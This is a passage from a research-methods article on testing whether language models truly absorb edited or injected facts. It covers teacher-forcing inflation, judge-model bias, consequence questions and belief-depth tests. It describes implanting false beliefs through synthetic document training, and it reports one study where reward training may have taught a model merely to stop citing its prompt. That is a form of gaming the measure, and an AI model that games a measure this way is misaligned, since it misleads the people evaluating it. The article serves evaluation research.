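For a second control, the tester would therefore write new answers both for Encyclopedic VQA questions that the model answers correctly and for ones it repeatedly gets wrong, matching the groups by topic, answer type and the subject's popularity. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) similarly separates its results by whether the model already knew the fact. Its researchers gave every fact a false object, such as Paris for the capital of Germany, and trained a small Qwen model that had known 30.0% of the originals. For the facts it hadn't known, the model then gave the false object in 55.6%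 of cases, neither answer in 37.2%, and the true answer for the first time in 7.1%. Even an unknown fact can therefore appear "outdated" after an injection.

### Giving the model part of the answer

Papers on knowledge editing often report success rates above 95%, far higher than any in MMKU-Bench. One reason is a scoring method called teacher forcing. A model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the tokens it has already written. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the tester places the expected answer after the question and checks all the model's predictions in a single pass. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself.

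Suppose the expected answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have replied "Albert Einstein". It gets the first word wrong, but teacher forcing then puts "Wilhelm" in its input, from which it may predict "Conrad" and then "Röntgen". If each word is one token, the model scores two out of three for an answer it would not have given. More generally, if a model has an independent 90% chance of predicting each token correctly given the correct preceding tokens, its teacher-forced score on five-token answers averages 90%, but it would write the whole answer correctly only about 59% of the time.

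Yang and colleagues measured how far such practices inflate results. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question sets, and used six editing methods to correct answers that a model had got wrong. They scored the same edited models first as editing papers usually do, and then in a way closer to ordinary use. These are the average success rates for single edits across methods and models.

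| Question set | Usual editing score | Realistic score |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Scores also fell steeply on the two older sets, so the new questions can't be the main cause. The researchers then changed one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the QAEdit questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

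| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing score | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add instructions to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Stop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a judge model instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

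Stopping teacher forcing lowered the scores by 8 to 38 points. The last change, letting the reply run past the length of the expected answer, lowered them even more for every method except GRACE. Editing papers usually cut the reply off at that length, which hides whatever the model would have written next. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". In the table, adding instructions alone removed more than half of GRACE's successes, which explains why it does so badly on reworded questions.

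MMKU-Bench avoids the first problem because Fu and colleagues search the model's own output. CEM still does not penalize errors that follow the right answer, so a reply like the one about April Fools' Day would count as correct. Catching these errors requires people or a judge model to read the whole reply.

### Judge models that know the true answer

A judge model can accept "the Federal Republic of Germany" as correct and reject "not Germany" as wrong. But it may also have learned in training that the animal really lives in Canada, and mark "Germany" wrong for that reason. Lee and colleagues measured this problem by giving judges false reference answers, as an earlier section describes. They also identified the conditions under which it is worst, and rewritten test sets closely match them.

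Judges made more errors on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, and more when the false answer was a famous person than an obscure one. The errors almost disappeared when the replacement answer matched the judge's own answer. The updates in MMKU-Bench are mostly to stable facts that models recall reliably, so a judge is likely to have a strong prior against the new answer.

This error would also distort comparisons. The answers to unknown facts are true, so a judge is less likely to reject them. If it wrongly rejected 15% of the correct replies to updates, InternVL's score on updates would fall from 35.2% to 29.9%, while its score on unknown facts would stay about the same. Yang and colleagues' results for CounterFact may be too low because they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the set's new answers are false. Their own set, QAEdit, has true answers, so this error is less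 likely to affect it.

Li and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge in their May 2026 paper, wrote instructions to guard against this. The instructions state that the task is counterfactual, that the supplied reference answers are the only authority, and that the judge must not correct them from its own knowledge. The judge must grade the model's final answer and fail any reply that gives several answers without choosing one or that rejects the reference answer in favour of another. The main warning, "Do not override them with real-world facts," appears in the general instructions and again just before the item.

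Such instructions help, but they may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o firmer instructions, its accuracy loss from random false references on one question set fell from 37.3 points to 22.5. With plausible false references, which are closer to those in an updating test, the loss fell only from 13.0 points to 11.2. Asking the judge to reason step by step, as Li and colleagues also do, reduced the loss to 8.1 points for plausible references but increased it from 48.7 points to 66.2 for random references on science questions. A new answer that is very different from the original can therefore make the judge less reliable, and it is also harder for the tested model to accept.

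It is unclear whether newer judges will avoid the problem. GPT-5 did well in Lee and colleagues' tests, and a version of Qwen3 trained to reason lost 7.2 points, while the ordinary version lost 28.9. *Task Matters* (2025), which also found that GPT-4o favours its own knowledge when judging, warns that stronger models could be worse. But it bases this warning on how GPT-5.2 performs when a text conflicts with its knowledge, not on the model's verdicts as a judge, so Lee and colleagues' direct measurements are better evidence.

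Before using a judge, a tester can measure its bias. For a few hundred items, a program writes one reply that gives the new answer and another that gives the original, and the judge marks both against the new answer. The judge's two error rates are the share of new answers it rejects and the share of original answers it accepts. The tester can then choose the judge and instructions that keep both rates low.

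The tester can also split the grading into two model calls so that the judge never has to accept a false statement. The first call receives the question and the reply, but not the reference answer, and extracts the final answer. The second receives only that answer and the reference, and decides whether they mean the same thing. Without the question, the judge has no reason to consider whether the reference is true.

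## Telling memorised answers from updated knowledge

Even with perfect scoring, a model can pass by memorising the answer, because the injection item and the test item have the same meaning and the same answer. The model only has to learn to pair this animal, and a question about its country, with "Germany".

People who update a model usually want it to use the new fact elsewhere, although a pairing that survives new wordings and pictures can be seen as a kind of knowledge and may be enough for a simple lookup service. A model that had really updated the animal's location to Germany would also place it in Europe, choose Germany over Canada when offered both, and direct a wildlife photographer to the right airport. Researchers have built tests for each of these abilities. A model can fail any of them for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so the unmodified model's performance on the same kind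 of question matters.

### Questions about consequences

The multi-step questions in *MQuAKE* test whether a model can work out the consequences of changed facts. One item makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. The answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

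In the main experiment, the researchers made the edits for one question at a time, so conflicts between items can't explain the results. After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer to 88.3% of direct questions, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 40.5% to 7.4%. Missing facts explain little of this drop, because in 84.6% of cases the edited model could still recall every fact in the chain.

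Written reasoning raised the edited model's score to 19.9% but made almost no difference to the unedited model, which scored 39.5%. GPT-J could therefore combine its original facts without writing out the steps, but it often needed the steps to combine the new ones, even though it recalled both kinds of fact when asked directly.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues sorted the effects of an edit by six criteria. Their test set, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits, and their main example gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table applies each criterion to that edit and to the habitat question. The last two columns show how often LLaMA 7B answered correctly, as a percentage, after false edits about well-known subjects, first with ROME and then with the new fact supplied in the prompt.

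| Criterion | Prince | Habitat question | ROME | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Germany's wildlife includes this animal | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I: continue from the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | The capital of the country where it lives is Berlin | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II: reach the subject through another fact | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | The animal on a certain town's coat of arms lives in Germany | 16.2 | 67.6 |
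| Subject aliasing | The same sibling under Prince's full name | The same country under the animal's Latin name | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | Not applicable, because the new answer replaces the old one | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | His mother is the same | Its biological family is the same | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so failed edits and missing background knowledge can't explain the low scores. The scores in the ROME column are roughly what memorisation would produce. The model gave the new answer under every other name for the subject, but it seldom worked out what followed from that answer. It also got most questions about the subject's other attributes wrong, so the edit had damaged its knowledge of neighbouring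 facts.

Putting the fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked much better. This shows a limit of consequence questions, because a model can reason correctly from a supposition without having updated its knowledge.

An edited model that fails a test question hasn't necessarily kept the old fact. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits. The model had given the original answer in 20.5% of them, a reply such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

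### Generating consequence questions automatically

Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations, which is slow and hard to extend to new subjects such as moths and churches. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. Their program finds the entities in each existing question and collects facts about them from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. A rule-mining program, AMIE3, then looks for regularities in those facts, and a language model uses them to write new questions.

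The largest reported gap was for GPT-2 Large after fine-tuning, which had an average F1 of 24.58 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.45 on the related ones. GPT-2 Medium after ROME scored 16.36 and 8.67. The scores on the edited facts are so low that most of the edits probably failed, leaving the model no new fact to reason from in those cases.

A third method, Knowledge Neurons, gave the opposite result, with GPT-2 XL scoring 1.34 on edited facts and 14.26 on related ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues regard this as promising, but the method barely taught the model the edits, so it can't have taught it their consequences. The model could probably already answer the related questions before it was edited. For example, one sample question is about Carl Sagan's occupation, which doesn't change when another fact is edited.

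Some of the rules are also unsound. In the paper's main example, an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, and her husband's expected nationality changes too, on the grounds that spouses typically share a citizenship. Many don't, so a model that leaves the husband British has made no mistake. Rule mining can still produce candidate questions with little effort, but the builder has to discard rules that have exceptions and questions whose answers don't depend on the edit.

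### When the consequences are undetermined

An invented change can leave related questions without a clear answer. If an edit credits a medieval church to an architect born in 1850, for example, a model that still gives the church's original date hasn't necessarily failed. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should change.

A builder can avoid much of this problem by testing only consequences that depend on the new answer and on facts that nobody would revise because of it. For example, if the new answer moves an animal to Germany, the builder can safely ask for the capital of the country where the animal lives, because the move gives no reason to doubt that Berlin is Germany's capital. It wouldn't be safe to ask whether the animal hibernates, because that may depend on the climate of its new home.

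The other solution is to extend the background stories described earlier so that they specify more of the false world. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote a several-paragraph description of each false fact, with background, supporting reasons and likely implications. One of their facts is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. This fact alone doesn't determine whether a year on Earth has a different length or some other mechanism preserves it, but the description can specify which.

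For the habitat question, the injected description might explain that early naturalists mislabelled their specimens and that every known population lives in southern Germany. The answer to "Are there wild populations in Canada?" is then a definite no. But if the description states that answer, the question tests only recall. The builder therefore has to leave some consequences out of the description and check that they still follow from it.

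### Changing the format

Fu and colleagues tested whether a model taught a fact with a picture can answer a text question about it, and the reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after full fine-tuning.

| Taught with | Tested with | InternVL: updates | InternVL: unknown facts | Qwen: updates | Qwen: unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Picture | 35.2 | 17.4 | 38.4 | 18.2 |
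| Picture | Text | 19.8 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 13.6 |
| Text | Picture | 27.6 | 11.7 | 32.2 | 14.7 |

When the test replaced the picture with the subject's name, InternVL's score on updates fell from 35.19% to 19.78%, a loss of 44% of its correct answers. Qwen lost 48%. One would expect such losses if many of the successes depended on the animal's appearance. Losses were similar with LoRA and all three kinds of preference training.

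However, the models rarely gave the original answers. InternVL's outdated rate was 5.53% on questions with pictures and 5.99% on text-only ones. If it had still linked the animal's name to the old fact, it should have answered "Canada" far more often. At least 74% of its text-only replies contained neither the old answer nor the new one.

The experiment also lacks two controls. Fu and colleagues did not test the models in text on facts taught in text, so part of the drop may be because the text-only questions are harder. They also give no text-only score for the unmodified models, which may not have recognised some of the subjects by name. The low scores show that picture training didn't make the new answers widely available in text, but they don't establish whether the cause was memorisation or unfamiliar names.

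Training on text carried over better to pictures, at 27.64% for InternVL and 32.16% for Qwen. Fu and colleagues suggest that text changes a model's knowledge of a subject more directly. The name may also help because it links the new answer to other training text about the animal, whereas the picture questions call it only "this animal". A builder who wants an update to work in both formats could teach each fact both ways, but would then need to test it with a different change of format.

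Scores on unknown facts fell less in the move from pictures to text, by about 21% for InternVL and 25% for Qwen. These scores were lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall. Game covers and film posters also often have the title printed on them, so a model could have learned some of these names from the training pictures.

### Multiple choice and the starting point

In the multiple-choice version of MMKU-Bench, accuracy was generally higher on unknown facts than on updated ones, whereas on open questions the correct rates were higher for updated facts. The multiple-choice options for an updated fact include the original answer, and Fu and colleagues conclude that these options revive traces of old knowledge.

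Different starting scores could produce the same reversal. An unmodified model that has learned that the animal lives in Canada will choose "Canada" almost every time, so its score for "Germany" starts near zero. On an unknown fact with four options, it would score about 25% by guessing, and more if it could rule out an option. If the injection then taught the model 20% of the items in each group and left its other answers unchanged, the model would score about 20% on the updates and 40% on the unknown facts, although it had learned the same share of each.

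A tester can separate the two explanations by giving the multiple-choice questions to the unmodified model and comparing the gains. In this example, the gain is 20 points on updates and 15 on unknown facts, so the apparent advantage of unknown facts comes entirely from guessing.

### Choosing between the new answer and the old one

In April 2026, Gu and colleagues used the choice between old and new answers as their main test. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 zsRE facts using three methods. AlphaEdit restricts parameter changes to protect other stored facts, RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to work out the changes, and UltraEdit needs no training of its own. The edited model first answered each question freely. It then received the same question with the original and new answers as lettered options, and replied with a letter.

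The term "surface compliance" refers to cases where the model writes the new answer but doesn't select it, as in the earlier "DC Universe" example.

| | Writes the new answer | Selects it | Selects it after reading a passage that supports the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

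With RLEdit, the model wrote 72.5% of the new answers in reply to open questions but selected only 41.9% in the choice test. So at least 42% of the new answers it wrote failed that test. The answers' probabilities did not reveal this problem. On average, RLEdit made the new answer thousands of times more likely than the original as a reply to the open question, yet the model usually chose the original when it saw both.

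RLEdit and UltraEdit seem to have changed the model's choices very little. In Gu and colleagues' table, the model selected the new answer slightly more often after editing with either method than before any editing, although they write that it did so less often.

AlphaEdit did much better, but it disturbed unrelated answers more than the other methods did, and general benchmark scores fell steadily as the number of edits grew. Its choices were also easy to overturn. After the model read a passage supporting its original answer, the rate fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%.

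These results don't apply directly to rewritten answers, because the new answers in this round were true. Partial memorisation may lead a model to select a true answer, which would explain how the unedited model reached 33.7%, but it doesn't help with false answers.

A second round, in which the researchers edited the same models again towards false answers, came closer to an updating test. The selection rate was 56.6% for AlphaEdit, 8.0% for UltraEdit and 8.4% for RLEdit. But these models had already been through 1,000 edits, so some of the fall may come from accumulated damage. The paper also gives no rate for the unedited model on the false answers.

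A third round restored the true answers, and AlphaEdit reached only 56.8%, compared with 79.4% in the first round. Changing the same fact repeatedly seems to get harder, which matters for facts such as who holds an office. MMKU-Bench changes each fact only once, so it doesn't measure this effect.

### Belief or sensitivity to format

A choice test could measure how a model handles options rather than its knowledge. Gu and colleagues checked this by varying the template for the unedited model. Swapping the order of the options only slightly changed how often it chose the new answer, from 40.7% to 38.4%. Adding an "uncertain" option raised that rate to about 50%. Placing an irrelevant passage before the question lowered the rate from 33.7% to 17.6%.

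Changes that have nothing to do with the fact can therefore move the result by 10 to 20 points, so the eight-point difference between RLEdit and the unedited model is too small to interpret. The gap of more than 30 points between the RLEdit model's written and selected answers is harder to dismiss, since none of these changes had so large an effect.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve belief, is that the model might hold the new fact but fail to connect it to the letter A or B. The choice test requires a letter, while the edits trained the model to produce certain words after a question. The researchers could test this by also offering the new answer beside an absurd alternative. If the model still avoided the new answer, the format would be the problem. Either way, the update has failed for someone who wants the model to use the fact if the model can't apply it to a two-option question.

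The test also took less than a minute to run on the whole set, so a builder can repeat it with several templates and in both orders. A result that holds across all of them is much better evidence than one percentage from a single template.

### How deeply a model holds a new fact

Slocum and colleagues combined several tests into a three-part measure of belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They use "belief" to mean measurable behaviour and internal states. One of their 24 false facts, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, illustrates the three parts.

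- **Generality.** The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks asks for the baking temperature, but the false fact should affect them all.
- **Robustness.** The researchers tell the model that its training included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text that contains the false fact, and have another model argue against the fact over four turns.
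- **Internal representation.** A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states for statements known to be true or false, judges whether the implanted fact looks like a true one.

They used these tests on three ways of implanting a fact, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, chosen from 20 that another model had written. For the second, AlphaEdit, they broke the long description of each false world into single-sentence facts. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on about 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

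The prompted model did well on generality, using the false temperature in its code and estimates, but it often abandoned that temperature when challenged. This confirms the limit of the RippleEdits results, where supplying the fact in the prompt also gave the best scores. In another check, a model told to pretend that a fact was true scored well on direct questions but poorly once asked to scrutinise its answers.

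AlphaEdit performed badly on all three parts. It scored 79.4% in the choice test, but selecting an answer is easier than using it in a new task. The facts were also harder, because AlphaEdit links a subject to a short object and the researchers had trouble fitting sentences about referendum margins and oven chemistry into that form. A fact in which only the country changes fits better, so these results may underestimate how AlphaEdit would do on MMKU-Bench.

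Document training usually worked. The models applied the facts to indirectly related problems, and in debate they often defended the facts using details from the invented documents. Asking a Qwen model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

### Why varied documents matter

In an experiment that bears directly on the memorisation objection, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were, from paraphrases of a single description to documents generated from many different prompts. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks and estimates that depended on the fact. Models that perform similarly on direct questions can therefore differ widely in how far they use what they have learned.

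MMKU-Bench fine-tunes the model on one question-and-answer pair per fact, with six passes over each pair, which is closer to training on paraphrases than on varied text. It then tests the model with direct questions, and variety in the training text hardly affected scores on that kind of test. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that the model could use the new fact in other tasks.

Closing the gap with documents would be expensive. Slocum and colleagues paid $16 to $80 per fact to generate them, depending on the model, so about 13,500 updates would cost between $216,000 and $1.1 million before any training. Fewer documents may be enough for ordinary facts, since the effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The researchers also mostly implanted one fact at a time, so it is uncertain whether thousands of facts would hold equally well in one model.

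### How plausibility affects depth

The 24 facts fall into four groups. The first contains invented events set after the model's training data ends, and the second contains false versions of earlier events. The third contains plausible technical claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The fourth contains plainly absurd claims, including the altered law of gravity.

Document training worked least well on the absurd facts. A model trained to accept the altered law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Whether the model "believed" the law therefore depends on which question the tester asks.

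The probes gave a similar result. An ordinary probe classified most facts implanted by documents as true, except the most absurd. Slocum and colleagues then used a smaller Llama model to train a stricter probe to separate implanted false facts from true ones. It identified most of the implanted facts, but missed all those about later events and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on traces of that wording.

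On most measures, the unmodified model's probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in how deeply it absorbed different facts. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were less predictive. A test-set builder can therefore use the probability gap between the original and new answers to estimate how deeply the model is likely to absorb an update.

Moving a Canadian animal's home to Germany contradicts the training data but not basic knowledge of the world, so the change resembles the false versions of earlier events. Deep updating should therefore be possible for many MMKU-Bench items. A far-fetched new answer would probably fail the depth tests with any method, so it would be little help in comparing methods. By contrast, the unmodified model already treated many of the invented later events as believable, so the tester has to subtract its score from the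 updated model's.

### A warning about training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger followed up this work in November 2026. They wanted one model that would treat any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew, so they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the marked part. Their belief rate is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

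The original model's belief rate was 9% on simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These rates are not comparable with MMKU-Bench scores, because in these tests the prompt contains the fact. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

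One smaller result involves training closer to the injection in MMKU-Bench. Adding more short question-and-answer pairs didn't raise the belief rate, and Sutradhar and Roger report that learning from such pairs didn't carry over to tasks that depend on the fact.

The trained model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, so the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without ever citing the prompt. Belief rates rose further, and on some tests came close to those of models trained on documents about a single fact. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without accepting the fact any more than before. The researchers warn that this makes their belief rates harder to trust.

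They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal states while it answered. These words were rare in the trained model but common when the original model processed the same false facts. This supports the behavioural results, but it is a single measure on one small model.

Updating tests face the same risk. Gao and colleagues, discussed earlier, trained models on multi-step questions and got much better multi-step answers. That may be a good way to update a model, but multi-step questions can then no longer test whether the model would use an updated fact in ways it hadn't practised. A tester has to keep at least one type of question out of every method's training.

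### A minimum set of extra questions

Five extra questions per item would cover most of the gaps in a direct test. The table shows them for the habitat question.

| Test | Question | Evidence of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | What is the capital of the country where this animal lives? | Berlin |
| Other format | The same question as the test item, with the animal's name instead of its picture | Germany |
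| Choice | Does this animal live in Germany or Canada? (asked in both orders) | Germany both times |
| Task | Plan a trip to photograph this animal in the wild. Which airport should I fly to? | An airport that serves its German habitat |
| Challenge | Are you sure? Reference books disagree. (asked after a correct direct answer) | The model keeps to Germany |

The tester first asks the unmodified model the same questions, with Canada as the expected country. If that model can't name Ottawa as the capital of the animal's home country, the consequence question is too hard for that item, and the tester drops the question. This comparison matters most for the challenge, because some models abandon any answer under pressure. If the unmodified model abandons "Canada" half the time, an updated model that abandons "Germany" half the time holds the new fact about as firmly as the unmodified model held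 the old one.

Only items with a correct direct answer need the extra questions, because the others have already failed. Suppose 300 of these items also passed the check on the unmodified model. After the injection, the model gives the answer that follows from the new fact, such as "Berlin", for 90 of them, or 30%. It gets 80% right on similar questions about animals that really do live in the new countries. Most of the new facts therefore fall short of ordinary knowledge, even though the model answered every direct question correctly.

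A random sample of 300 direct successes gives each percentage to within about six points. InternVL had roughly 4,700 direct successes on MMKU-Bench after full fine-tuning, so a sample would be enough for most comparisons. A program can score the consequence, format and choice questions, but a person or a judge model has to read the replies to the task and the challenge. Sutradhar and Roger gave their judge descriptions of the true and false worlds without saying which was which, and asked which one the reply fitted, allowing "ambiguous" as a third verdict. A judge is then less likely to reject "Germany" merely because it is untrue, although a judge that has learned about the animal may still recognise which description is true.
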